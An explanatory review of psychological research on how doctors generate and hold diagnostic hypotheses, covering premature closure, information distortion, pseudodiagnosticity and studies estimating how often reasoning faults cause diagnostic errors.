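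Only one person in the bottom row, a senior trainee from the expert group, had thought of the right diagnosis. This doctor compared all three kinds of stenosis on five findings and still chose the wrong one, so the mistake was in weighing the diagnoses. It is hard to say what the other three would have concluded if they had rejected valvular stenosis, because they had no alternative in mind.

Feltovich and colleagues suggest two possible gaps in memory that could explain why the six didn't think of the disease, if they knew of it. Perhaps they hadn't linked anything in the boy's file to subvalvular stenosis, so no finding could bring it to mind. Even then, thinking of valvular stenosis might have reminded them of the subvalvular kind. It didn't, which suggests they had learned about the two separately.

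The interviews were an easier test than the task, because it is much easier to describe a disease when asked about it by name than to think of it unprompted. Doctors have to think of diseases unprompted, since patients don't arrive with a list of possibilities. One participant who misdiagnosed Case 2 telephoned the researchers the next day to say that the answer had "dawned on him in the shower".

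### Competitor sets

The three kinds of aortic stenosis form a "logical competitor set" (the LCS in the study's title), a group of conditions similar enough for doctors to consider them together. Moller drew up a set for each case, and the researchers checked it against a standard reference book and added some diseases.

The two faculty members appeared to remember such diseases as a group, but used the group differently. One of them, called E3 in the study, named all three kinds of stenosis as soon as the vibration in the boy's chest came up. When the click turned out to be missing, E3 already had the alternatives to compare, and even considered a very severe form of valvular stenosis that can occur without a click. Feltovich and colleagues call this method precaution.

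The other, E4, was blunter: "Until proved otherwise, now, he must have valvular aortic stenosis." After reading in the next finding that there was no click, E4 dropped that diagnosis and named the other two. The researchers call this method "extraction". It takes less effort, because the doctor follows up one disease at a time, but it works only if the doctor knows that disease precisely enough to notice when something doesn't fit. Among the eight who failed, even those who did notice either had no alternative ready or were unwilling to switch to it.

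A doctor using extraction and a doctor with only one idea look the same until a finding contradicts the idea. Case 3 was a straightforward heart defect with no misleading findings, and everyone diagnosed it correctly. E3 still went through all five members of the competitor set. E4 mentioned only the right one, as did one student and three of the trainees. Feltovich and colleagues argue that their account of extraction predicts this. It does, but E4 could also have mentioned only one disease because E4 had no competitor set in mind. Case 4 gives somewhat better evidence for their account. E4 again mentioned only one disease from the set, but when asked for hunches after the X-ray, E4 also named the general group that disease belongs to.

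Case 2 shows what can happen when a doctor groups diseases unhelpfully. A five-year-old had heart sounds typical of a hole between the heart's two upper chambers, but the child's skin was slightly blue, and a simple hole leaves the skin pink. The child had total anomalous pulmonary venous connection, in which all four veins from the lungs join the wrong side of the heart. Blood that has picked up oxygen then mixes with blood that hasn't, which makes the skin look blue.

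Only four people reached the right diagnosis, again the two faculty members and two trainees. Five never mentioned it. Four chose the partial form of the same condition, in which only some of the veins are misplaced and the skin stays pink. Of the four diseases in the set, three of these people had considered only the hole until an X-ray showed a shadow typical of the partial form. They then switched to that form and never mentioned the total form, although the two names differ by one word.

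Feltovich and colleagues think these three were "stuck in a chunk". Textbooks divide children's heart disease into "blue" conditions, which turn the skin blue, and "pink" ones, which don't. The hole and the partial form are pink and the total form is blue, so someone who begins with the hole is searching the wrong half of the classification for the total form. The faculty members seemed to also group together diseases that send too much blood through the right side of the heart, whether pink or blue. This group includes all four diseases in the competitor set.

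Others went wrong in Case 2 after thinking of the right disease. One trainee rejected it, mistakenly believing that a five-year-old was too old to have it. Two students tried to explain the findings with several heart defects at once. One of them concluded that the two great arteries were attached the wrong way round and that there were three other defects. A child with that combination would be very unlikely to survive for five years without treatment.

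In Case 4, most of the trainees' errors were of this kind too. The patient was a four-day-old baby with pulmonary atresia, in which solid tissue blocks the way from the heart to the lungs. All four trainees considered all three diseases in the competitor set, including the right one, but three of them chose tricuspid atresia, a blockage at a different valve. An electrical recording of the heart helps to tell the two diseases apart. The trainees correctly applied the textbook rule, by which the baby's reading of 50 degrees pointed to tricuspid atresia. But the rule was too crude, because the experts expected a reading nearer zero in that disease.

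| Case | Right diagnosis | Students correct | Trainees correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subvalvular aortic stenosis | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | Total anomalous pulmonary venous connection | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | Pulmonary atresia | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

E3, the cautious expert, was the only one who got Case 4 wrong. E3 had considered all three diseases but settled on Ebstein's malformation. Considering all the competing diseases makes a correct diagnosis possible but doesn't guarantee it.

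The study had only twelve participants, and each of the two expert methods came from a single doctor. Moller also worked in the same department as E3 and E4. If cardiologists in Minnesota grouped diseases in a way that others didn't, E3 and E4 would have looked more expert by Moller's standard than by someone else's. Participants may also have thought of a disease without mentioning it, even while thinking aloud. But these limits don't easily explain the main finding, that people who could describe a disease in an interview went through an entire case of it without naming it.

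### A memory model of the first list

Feltovich and colleagues described what experts' memories seem to contain. Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, proposed HyGene, a model of how people search memory for explanations. They meant it to apply to clinicians, accountants tracing an error, and anyone else who has to explain what they observe.

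In the model, a patient's findings, such as a cough and breathlessness, remind the doctor of past patients. The more closely a past patient resembles this one, the stronger the reminder. The doctor then recalls the diseases those patients had, but working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for only a few. The doctor judges how probable a disease is by comparing it only with the others in working memory.

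A simplified example shows why common diseases come to mind first. Suppose a doctor remembers 40 patients with bronchitis, each with a similarity to the new patient of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two patients with a rare lung disease, each with a similarity of 0.9. The similarities add up to 24 for bronchitis and 1.8 for the rare disease, so bronchitis comes to mind much more readily, even though the rare disease is the better match. A doctor who has never seen the rare disease has no patient with it to remember, which would fit the Welsh finding that doctors were more likely to list a diagnosis if they had seen a similar case.

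Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, give the rule for the final comparison. Write s(A) for the strength of the evidence for disease A, and s(B) for the combined strength of the alternatives the person is considering. Then

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the strengths are 6 for bronchitis, 3 for asthma and 3 for emphysema. A doctor who keeps all three in mind will put the probability of bronchitis at 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. A doctor who forgets emphysema will put it at 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. The omission makes the doctor more confident, much as leaving out cause D did in the calculation with Bayes's theorem, but here the error comes from the limits of memory.

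The model therefore predicts that if a doctor judges the three diseases one at a time and can compare each with only its strongest rival, the probabilities will add up to more than 100%. Bronchitis gets 67%, and asthma and emphysema get 33% each, for a total of 133%. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity, because people give a broad possibility, such as "anything except bronchitis", a lower probability than its parts add up to. The effect should be larger when people have less working memory to spare.

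Sprenger and colleagues tested this by distracting people while they judged probabilities. In two experiments, subadditivity increased, as HyGene predicts. In a third, people were distracted while they learned the information but not while they made their judgements. They still gave higher probabilities than people who had learned without distraction, which HyGene had not predicted. The number of hypotheses they generated accounted for the whole effect. They had learned the material less well, so they could think of fewer alternatives, and each one they thought of seemed more likely. The result counts against HyGene's details but supports the broader idea that an incomplete list of hypotheses makes people overconfident.

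Earlier experiments that Sprenger and colleagues describe also fit that idea. People mostly generated the more probable alternatives and left out the less probable ones. People with a larger working memory or more time compared more alternatives and tended to give lower probabilities.

The order of the findings also matters, though researchers disagree about how. *Temporal Dynamics of Hypothesis Generation* (Lange, Thomas and Davelaar, 2012) examines the effects of order and timing. A grant summary on the funding database Grantome describes an experiment by the same three researchers in which people saw four pieces of information one after another. Only one was useful, and it influenced the diagnosis more when it came late. In *Working memory dynamics bias the generation of beliefs* (2013), Lange, Thomas and colleagues also varied the speed, showing symptoms for as little as 180 milliseconds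 each, and again found that how the symptoms arrived biased the hypotheses people generated.

Yet *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a 2026 paper that relies on the same theory of memory, cites evidence that early cues influence diagnosis more than later ones. The two claims may be about different moments. A symptom that someone has just read is fresh in working memory, so it may have the most influence on which hypotheses come to mind. But doctors usually form their hypotheses within minutes, so even the latest symptom they have heard by then came early in the consultation. After that, the hypotheses affect which evidence the doctor looks for.

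HyGene only partly explains the research on doctors. A limited working memory would account for short lists, but not for why a list should end with a grave disease. In the model, findings bring diseases to mind, but for E3 and E4, diseases seemed to bring each other to mind. Mehlhorn also found that people's behaviour didn't fully match the predictions of a model based purely on memory. Deliberate thinking may account for some of the difference, since a doctor can also work through the possible causes of a symptom.

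## How does an early hypothesis change the reading of later evidence?

An early hypothesis can change which signs a doctor notices, what the doctor asks next and how much each finding counts. In a real consultation these effects are hard to tell apart. If the notes don't mention a finding that contradicts the diagnosis, the doctor may not have seen it, may never have looked for it, or may have explained it away, as some participants did with the missing heart click. Researchers have therefore designed experiments to study the effects separately.

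### Noticing signs

LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks (2001), in *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy*, showed medical students and residents textbook photographs of patients with fairly well-known diseases, such as lupus and stomach cancer. Before making a diagnosis, participants judged how plausible one suggested diagnosis was, either the correct one or a believable alternative. According to the summary in Hannah and Brooks (2006), *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, suggesting a diagnosis shifted the probability that participants would accept it by 20% to 70%. It also changed what they reported seeing, so that more of the signs they listed fitted the suggestion.

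Students may have changed their diagnosis out of deference, assuming that nobody would suggest lupus without a reason. The change in the signs they reported is harder to explain by deference, though a student who had already settled on lupus might list its signs to justify the answer.

LeBlanc ran further experiments for a thesis, *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features* (2000), using photographs and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The experiments varied how credible the suggested diagnosis was, how many diagnoses people could choose from, and whether they heard a second suggestion later. These changes had a large effect on the diagnosis people reached but only a small one on the signs they reported. Having a diagnosis in mind seemed to matter more than believing it strongly. People also did not reinterpret the signs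 after hearing a later, competing suggestion. LeBlanc concludes that clinicians who have seen the evidence one way are unlikely to see and label it differently afterwards.

LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught students ten ECG diagnoses and then showed them new ECGs, each with a suggested diagnosis. They told some students which three diagnoses were possible. The suggestion influenced these students' reports of the ECG as much as it influenced the reports of students who had all ten diagnoses to consider.

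Suggestions might work only because medical signs are ambiguous. Other physicians had rated the key signs in the photographs as unambiguous, but they might have known the diagnosis at the time. Hannah and Brooks therefore replaced the patients with line drawings of four imaginary species. Each species had a typical torso, tail and number of legs, and an animal belonged to a species if it had at least two of these three features. People trained until they could classify the animals reliably. They then saw new animals with two features of their own species and one of another, and had up to 30 seconds for each, which was nearly always more than they needed.

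Before classifying an animal, people rated how likely it was to belong to a suggested species. Among those who said they used a list of features but didn't count them, the suggestion had more influence when an animal's odd feature looked exactly as it had on the other species during training. This group chose the wrong species for about 21% of the animals when the researchers had suggested the right one, and about 34% when they had suggested the wrong one. A suggestion can therefore mislead people even when they have learned the typical features, have enough time and are looking at clear drawings.

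### When the hypothesis is right

A hypothesis can also help a doctor notice signs that are really there. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, showed students and experts head-and-shoulders photographs that each contained a key sign of the patient's disease. Both groups often missed signs that were in plain view. When the researchers described the signs in words, diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% in both groups.

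Both groups also reported more of the key signs when the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis. Brooks and colleagues found that the correct suggestion made people better at seeing which signs were in the photographs. It didn't just make them readier to say that any sign was present, which would also have led them to report more signs that weren't there.

An earlier thesis by LeBlanc, *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis* (1996), compared this with reading. People detect a letter more easily in a word than on its own. In one well-known model, the letters activate the memory of a word, which makes the word's letters easier to detect. If the wrong word is activated, people can detect letters that aren't there. If diseases and signs work like words and letters, a doctor with a diagnosis in mind will notice its signs more easily and, if the diagnosis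 is wrong, may for the same reason see signs that aren't there.

Research on reading X-rays offers some support. Radiologists reported more fractures when they knew where the patient was tender, and more abnormalities when they had a tentative diagnosis. But LeBlanc points out that the history in these studies always matched the patient's actual condition, so the radiologists might have inferred the extra findings from the history without seeing any more on the film.

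In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (1992), Norman, Brooks and colleagues paired difficult chest films with invented patient histories. The films came from healthy patients and from patients with bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. A healthy patient's film could come with a history that suggested disease, and vice versa. The histories changed how radiologists rated both the diagnosis and the features on the film.

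Experiments like these can't show whether early hypotheses do more good than harm, because the researchers decide how often the suggestion is wrong. In ordinary practice, that depends on how often the doctor's first idea is right, which varies with the setting. Elstein and Schwarz point out that psychologists studying diagnostic reasoning have concentrated on mistakes, that nobody has established how common those mistakes are, and that experts are very likely to be right in most cases.

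### Weighing the evidence

Doctors can also see a finding clearly and misjudge its importance. Psychologists use the term "information distortion" for reading new evidence as more favourable to the leading hypothesis than it is. For most symptoms, no exact figure exists for how favourable the evidence really is, so psychologists measure distortion against the judgement of doctors who have no leading hypothesis.

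Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, did this with 102 doctors and a control group of 36. One patient was tired and might have diabetes or depression. Another was breathless, from either chronic lung disease or heart failure. The third had chest pain that could come from the heart or from the muscles and bones. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, used the same cases to test whether doctors exaggerate the support for their favoured diagnosis or play down the support for its rival.

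In the 2014 study, 96 family doctors first read three findings that strongly favoured one of two diagnoses. The researchers call these findings the steer, and they randomly assigned half of the doctors to a steer towards one diagnosis and half to a steer towards the other. The doctors then read four neutral findings, which supported both diagnoses equally. After each neutral finding, they rated how much it supported each diagnosis, on two separate 11-point scales, and said which diagnosis now seemed more likely.

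A control group of 43 doctors rated the same findings in a jumbled order, each as if it belonged to a different patient. They never learned enough about anyone to form a leading diagnosis. The researchers then calculated two scores for each finding:

distortion towards the leader = doctor's rating for the leading diagnosis − average control rating for that diagnosis

distortion against the rival = average control rating for the rival − doctor's rating for the rival

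Suppose the control doctors give a finding an average rating of 4 for both diabetes and depression. A doctor who already suspects diabetes rates it 4.2 for diabetes and 3.1 for depression, a distortion of 0.2 towards diabetes and 0.9 against depression. These ratings are invented, but the distortions roughly match the averages that Nurek and colleagues found.

| Comparison | Towards the leader | Against the rival |
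|---|---|---|
| 96 doctors, against a separate control group | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 85 other doctors, against their own control ratings | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The scores in the middle column did not differ significantly from zero. On average, the doctors judged fairly well how a finding fitted their favoured diagnosis, but underrated its support for the rival diagnosis when it fitted both. Individual doctors varied in the first group, where 31 mainly played down the rival, 17 mainly exaggerated support for their favoured diagnosis, and the other 48 showed no reliable difference.

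A doctor may rate a finding differently from the control group because of training or experience, and the calculation would count that difference as distortion. To address this objection, the researchers had the 85 doctors in the second group rate the findings under both conditions, a month apart, and compared each doctor's two sets of ratings. This comparison gave nearly the same results.

Nurek and colleagues gave the doctors both diagnoses and asked about each one every time. Even so, the doctors undervalued the evidence for the one they didn't favour.

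The distortion was less than one point on an 11-point scale, and the doctors' initial leaning influenced their final judgment more. But distortion can accumulate, because the more likely a doctor thought the leading diagnosis, the more they distorted the next finding. Greater distortion was also associated with greater final confidence. A long run of neutral findings might therefore turn a moderate suspicion into a strong one.

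Small distortions may have serious results when one of the possible conditions is dangerous. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family doctors a case of chest pain with some features of a heart problem and some of a muscular one. The doctors should have considered a heart problem because it could kill the patient, but 47 of them (56%) diagnosed only a muscular one.

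Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, studied the process up to the doctor's decision about referral. They gave each of 148 family doctors the case of a patient who might have a common, mild condition or a rare, serious one. The clinical findings never ruled out the serious condition, so the doctor should have referred the patient to a specialist. The odds of choosing the mild diagnosis at the end were almost five times as high for doctors who had started with it. Of the doctors who chose the mild diagnosis, 70% didn't refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who chose the serious one.

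In the statistical analysis, distortion accounted for the whole link between the first diagnosis and the last. But the researchers didn't assign the first diagnosis at random, which weakens this evidence. A doctor who had learned to associate a symptom with the mild condition might start with that diagnosis and also rate the symptom as supporting it. The earlier comparison of doctors with themselves suggests that such differences in knowledge don't explain much of the distortion, but it involved different cases.

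### Choosing the next question

Doctors who interpret every answer correctly can still go wrong by asking about only one disease. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash, and the doctor considered diseases A and B equally likely before taking these symptoms into account. The doctor favours A, looks up how often it causes each symptom, and finds that it causes a fever in 80% of cases and a rash in 60%. These figures seem to support A.

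But the doctor also needs the figures for B. A finding's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one disease divided by its probability under the other. The table shows two possible sets of figures for B, assuming each disease produces the two symptoms independently.

| | Disease A | Disease B, if its symptoms differ | Disease B, if its symptoms are similar |
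|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Patients with a rash | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Combined likelihood ratio, A to B | | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 0.67 = 0.67 |
| Probability that this patient has A | | 89% | 40% |

The column for A is the same in both situations, yet A is very likely in one and less likely than B in the other. The doctor would not learn which situation applies by looking up more symptoms of A. A single figure from a column for B would help more. If the doctor knows that 80% of patients with A have a fever, it is most useful to find out what percentage of patients with B have one.

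Psychologists call it pseudodiagnosticity when people treat figures about one disease as if they could distinguish it from another. Kern and Doherty tested medical students for it in 1982, and Wolf, Gruppen and Billi tested junior hospital doctors in 1985. Both teams described patients who might have either of two diseases and let participants choose which figures to see. Many chose figures about only one disease, although they needed to compare the two.

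In a real consultation, unlike in this task, an experienced doctor may already know how common a fever is in both diseases, and so can ask about it with both in mind. Asking only about signs of the favoured disease is also sensible if the doctor chooses signs that rarely occur in the other. The experiments show that people can misunderstand what makes evidence useful, but they don't measure how often doctors ask patients the wrong questions.

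*The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers* (Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence that first impressions affect the questions doctors ask. It examined family doctors' diagnoses of patients who might have cancer but had no alarm symptoms. The doctors' first impressions were strongly associated with their later diagnoses. The number of cancer-related questions they asked explained 29% of that association, so most of it must have arisen in other ways, perhaps including how they interpreted the answers.

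Asking more questions may not be enough. In the 2016 study of referrals, doctors who chose the mild diagnosis had requested about as many findings as those who chose the serious one, but they interpreted their findings differently.

### Who changes their mind?

A doctor's initial confidence is one of the better predictors of how they will respond to later evidence. In one experiment from *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 248 family doctors read about patients with chest pain or constipation, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then request up to seven more findings, such as a normal resting ECG. The researchers had designed these findings to provide almost no diagnostic information. The doctors requested an average of 4.3 findings and changed their diagnosis in 17% of cases.

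For each additional point of certainty, doctors made about 8% fewer requests, and their odds of changing the diagnosis were about a third lower. Both could be reasonable, because a doctor with good reasons for being certain should ask less and change less. Doctors also rated the new findings as supporting their diagnosis more strongly, by about half a point for each point of certainty. That is more suspicious because the findings were nearly uninformative, but it isn't conclusive. Confident doctors might give higher ratings to everything, and this experiment had no control group like the one in the distortion studies.

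Doctors were also more attached to mild diagnoses than to serious ones. After seeing the extra findings, those who had started with a mild diagnosis became 1.2 points more certain of it on average, while those who had started with a serious one became 0.4 points less certain. Some of this makes sense in family practice, but it also means the doctors held most firmly to diagnoses that could lead them to overlook a dangerous disease.

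Kourtidis and colleagues also gave the doctors a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. Doctors with higher scores asked for more findings, but the researchers detected no link between the scores and how the doctors rated the findings or whether they changed their diagnosis. Doctors who are willing to collect more evidence may therefore not interpret it any more fairly.

How experience affects a doctor's willingness to reconsider is less clear. In the 2012 distortion study, doctors with more than ten years in practice distorted less than their colleagues, with an average score of 1.04 compared with 1.78. In *Swapping horses midstream* (2010), Eva and colleagues showed physicians a patient with possible coronary heart disease and asked for an initial impression halfway through the case. In this study, however, less experienced physicians were more likely to change their minds, as were those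 who first suspected something other than heart disease.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Less experienced doctors may have more reason to change their minds if their first impressions are worse, and a doctor can also abandon a correct diagnosis. *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* (Krupat et al., 2017) describes a similar disagreement. Early studies suggested that experienced clinicians diagnose more accurately, while more recent ones suggest that they may be biased in forming and confirming hypotheses. Krupat and colleagues gave 75 participants, including medical students and residents, cases in which inconsistent information appeared midway. They looked for factors associated with both overcoming premature closure and reaching the right diagnosis, which is a better standard than changing one's mind alone.

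### Does early or late information count for more?

Elstein and Schwarz report that doctors give more weight to information presented later in a case, although under Bayes's theorem the order of the findings shouldn't matter. This is the opposite of what we would expect if early hypotheses distort the reading of later evidence, because the first findings would then have too much influence.

The 2014 study by Nurek and colleagues can be used to check whether the order of evidence affects diagnosis. In each doctor's last case, three further findings followed the neutral ones and contradicted the diagnosis suggested at the start. The researchers had used the same three findings to steer other doctors towards the rival diagnosis. By the end, every doctor with that case had seen the same information, and only the order differed. If order had no effect, about as many doctors should have favoured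 the diagnosis suggested at the start as the one suggested at the end.

Of the 96 doctors, 32 favoured the early diagnosis, 52 favoured the late one and 12 were undecided. Among the 85 doctors in the second group, the numbers were 30, 46 and 9. In both groups, more doctors favoured the late diagnosis than the early one, so the later findings had more influence, even though about a third of the doctors held on to the diagnosis they had started with.

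The doctors had interpreted the evidence with a bias against the rival diagnosis, but the bias was less than a point per finding, and three strong findings could outweigh it. The procedure may also have given the later findings more weight, because doctors rated them one at a time but had read the early information that steered them toward the first diagnosis all at once.

In the 2012 study, which used the same cases, a larger share of doctors kept to the steer. Of those who had initially accepted it, 56% kept to it after the contradictory findings, compared with at most 40% (32 of 81) in the first group of the 2014 study. The two studies used different doctors, so chance may explain some of the gap. They also collected the ratings differently. In 2012, doctors marked each finding on a single scale that ran from one diagnosis to the other, whereas in 2014 they rated how well it fitted each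 diagnosis separately. Having to consider the rival diagnosis on its own may have made it easier for doctors to change their minds.

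## How many diagnostic errors are due to premature closure?

Nobody knows reliably what percentage of diagnostic errors are due to premature closure. Researchers who collected wrong diagnoses and looked for the causes have put it near the top of several lists, but the percentages are unreliable because reviewers count closure in different ways and usually know how a case ended before they judge the doctor's reasoning. Experiments show that an early hypothesis can mislead doctors, but they don't show how often this happens to real patients, because the researchers usually pick cases that are likely to mislead.

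### One hundred errors

The best-known collection of diagnostic errors is in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, for which Graber, Franklin and Gordon studied 100 errors involving internists. They found the errors through hospital quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, then read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the errors involved an injury, and 33 patients died.

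In seven cases the researchers found no fault with anyone. In the other 93 they identified 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Cognitive factors (faults in the doctor's thinking) contributed to 74% of the errors, and system factors, such as poor procedures, teamwork or communication, contributed to 65%. Since only 93 cases had either kind, 46 must have had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, but it seldom occurred alone. If a doctor settled on a diagnosis too soon and the hospital also mislaid a test result, a count of factors doesn't show which mattered more.

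The researchers described faulty knowledge as uncommon. *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis* (Graber, Castro and colleagues, 2024), a guide for hospitals that review their own errors, attributes 3% of the errors to faulty knowledge, 14% to missing or misread data, and 83% to faulty synthesis, or mistakes in how the doctor put the information together. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* also gives the 3% as a share of errors. But faulty synthesis is a cognitive factor, and only 74% of the cases had any cognitive factor, so it can't have occurred in 83% of them. The three figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of the cognitive factors. Presenting them as shares of the errors makes gaps in knowledge look rarer than they were. If 300 of the 548 factors were cognitive, for example, 3% would be nine factors, which could have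 come from nine different cases, or 12% of the 74 cases with a cognitive factor.

A collection of errors also can't show how much closure raises the risk of error, because it contains no correct diagnoses for comparison. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, misdiagnoses 100 of them, and stops at the first plausible diagnosis in 70 of those 100. Reviewers who see only the errors will find early stopping in 70% of them, however often the doctor stopped early with the other 900 patients. If the doctor stopped early for 630 of those 900, the error rate is 10% with or without early stopping. If the doctor stopped early for only 180 of them, the error rate is 28% after stopping early and 4% otherwise.

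### Physicians' reports and patients' records

Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, collected a much larger sample by asking physicians to describe errors they had made or seen, which yielded 583 usable reports from 283 physicians. They sorted the errors using the DEER taxonomy, a list of the points at which a diagnosis can go wrong, and assigned one main cause to each.

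Testing went wrong in 44% of the errors and the doctor's assessment in 32%. The most common specific failure was considering the right diagnosis late or not at all, which was the main cause of 19% of all the errors and 24% of the most serious ones. This failure was the main cause of 46% of missed pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs), while the leading problems in missed cancers were tests that were not ordered in time or were misread.

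Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that testing errors and assessment errors can be hard to tell apart. If a doctor doesn't order a scan for a blood clot because she never thought of one, a reviewer could classify the error as either. The reports were also short, and 68% of them concerned other people's errors, so a physician who wrote that a colleague had not considered a disease may have been guessing. The researchers say they can't calculate how often such errors occur.

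Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, could calculate the rate of diagnostic errors because they started from patient records in general, not only those with errors. They put the records of 3,557 patients from five Swiss hospitals in random order, and two internists reviewed them until they had found at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error. This took 347 records, of which 52 (15%) contained an error. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, gives 10% to 15% as the typical range of estimates for medicine as a whole.

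Marx and colleagues used the DEER taxonomy too, but their percentages look nothing like those from the survey:

| | 583 errors reported by physicians | 52 patients with errors in their records |
|---|---|---|
| Causes counted | One main cause per error | Every contributing cause |
| Right diagnosis not considered, or considered late | 19% | 77% |
| Needed test not ordered, or ordered late | 11% | 60% |

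Much of the gap probably comes from how causes were counted. The Swiss reviewers found an average of 6.7 contributing causes per error, so a cause could appear in most cases without being the main one in many of them. They could also search the full records for causes.

Neither percentage is a rate of premature closure. The taxonomy has no category of that name, and a doctor who never considered the right diagnosis may not have had any reasonable alternative to dismiss too early. The category for putting too much weight on a competing diagnosis is perhaps closer to premature closure, and it applied to 26 of the 52 Swiss patients. At least 14 patients' diagnoses must have involved both problems.

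The Swiss study gives a rate of error but can't show whether closure causes errors, because the reviewers classified reasoning faults only in the patients with errors. They also found it hard to agree on what counted as an error. Working separately, both reviewers identified an error in only 18 patients, and they had initially disagreed about most of the 52 patients finally judged to have had one.

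### Recognising closure afterwards

The patient in Newman-Toker's article was a 44-year-old man who came to hospital with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, gave him steroids and another drug, and sent him home when he improved. He felt well for the next month, but his scans kept getting worse. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling with language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

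Reviewers of his notes saw that the doctors had gradually come to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain, although the scans contradicted it. Newman-Toker calls this premature closure and anchoring, but also considers vasculitis a reasonable working diagnosis, because it explained all the man's recent symptoms. Newman-Toker thinks the doctors gave too much weight to his improvement on steroids, since steroids also relieve the swelling around a brain tumour. The doctors also may not have known how unsure the pathologist was about the biopsy.

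The evidence for closure is better here than in many cases because the notes record the growing certainty. But if the second biopsy had confirmed vasculitis, a reviewer might have read the same notes as showing a sensible decision to persist with the treatment. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, measured how hindsight affects reviewers. They asked 37 physicians to read eight case descriptions and pick out the cognitive biases in each from a list. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, report that the last sentence of each description revealed the outcome.

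The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, even though the outcome gave no information about the quality of the reasoning. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. In ordinary life, a bad outcome is some evidence of bad reasoning, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to look harder after one.

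The physicians didn't agree on which biases were present, either. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For individual biases, it ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If two reviewers each said that closure was present in half of the cases, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance and on only 52% with a kappa of 0.044. Kappa was much higher, at 0.58, when two of the researchers in the American survey each sorted the same reports by the step at which the diagnosis failed. Reviewers seem to agree roughly on where a diagnosis went wrong, but not on which bias was responsible.

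The reviewers belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew more about biases than most doctors. But the cases were deliberately ambiguous, and the reviewers couldn't question the doctor involved. They might agree more on a blatant example of bias. The experiment shows that reviewers' labels are unreliable, but not that doctors are unbiased.

In *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) regards premature closure as a "convenient label" for how a doctor reaches a wrong diagnosis, not as a cause of it. Such a label can depend entirely on the outcome. If a doctor decides that a patient's chest pain is heartburn and looks no further, we call the decision efficient if it was heartburn and premature if it was a heart attack. Blaming premature closure then adds nothing to saying that the doctor missed the heart attack. Premature closure can explain an error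 only if we can recognise the closure as premature without knowing that the diagnosis was wrong.

Al Essa and colleagues tried to do this with reading time, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Their students spent an average of 0.44 seconds per word on a case when a misleading detail came at the start, 0.46 when it came late, and 0.49 when there was none. The researchers conclude that only an early misleading detail shortens reading, because the time with a late one did not differ significantly from the time with none. But the late figure is about halfway between the other two, so the evidence that early and late details have different effects is weak. The researchers had also told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged them to stop reading carefully.

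### Bias or missing knowledge?

If reviewers can't reliably identify biases, it is hard to say how many errors biases cause. Some researchers, the best known being the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, think biases cause many errors and that doctors can learn to counter them. Others, including Geoff Norman, Jonathan Sherbino and Sandra Monteiro, think missing knowledge causes more errors than biases do.

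In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) examined 30 serious diagnostic failures from two emergency departments. They selected only cases in which the doctor was willing to go through the decisions in detail, and also recorded conditions such as fatigue. They identified 168 instances of bias, or five to six per case. Anchoring was the most common, appearing in 16 cases, while premature closure and confirmation bias each appeared in 10.

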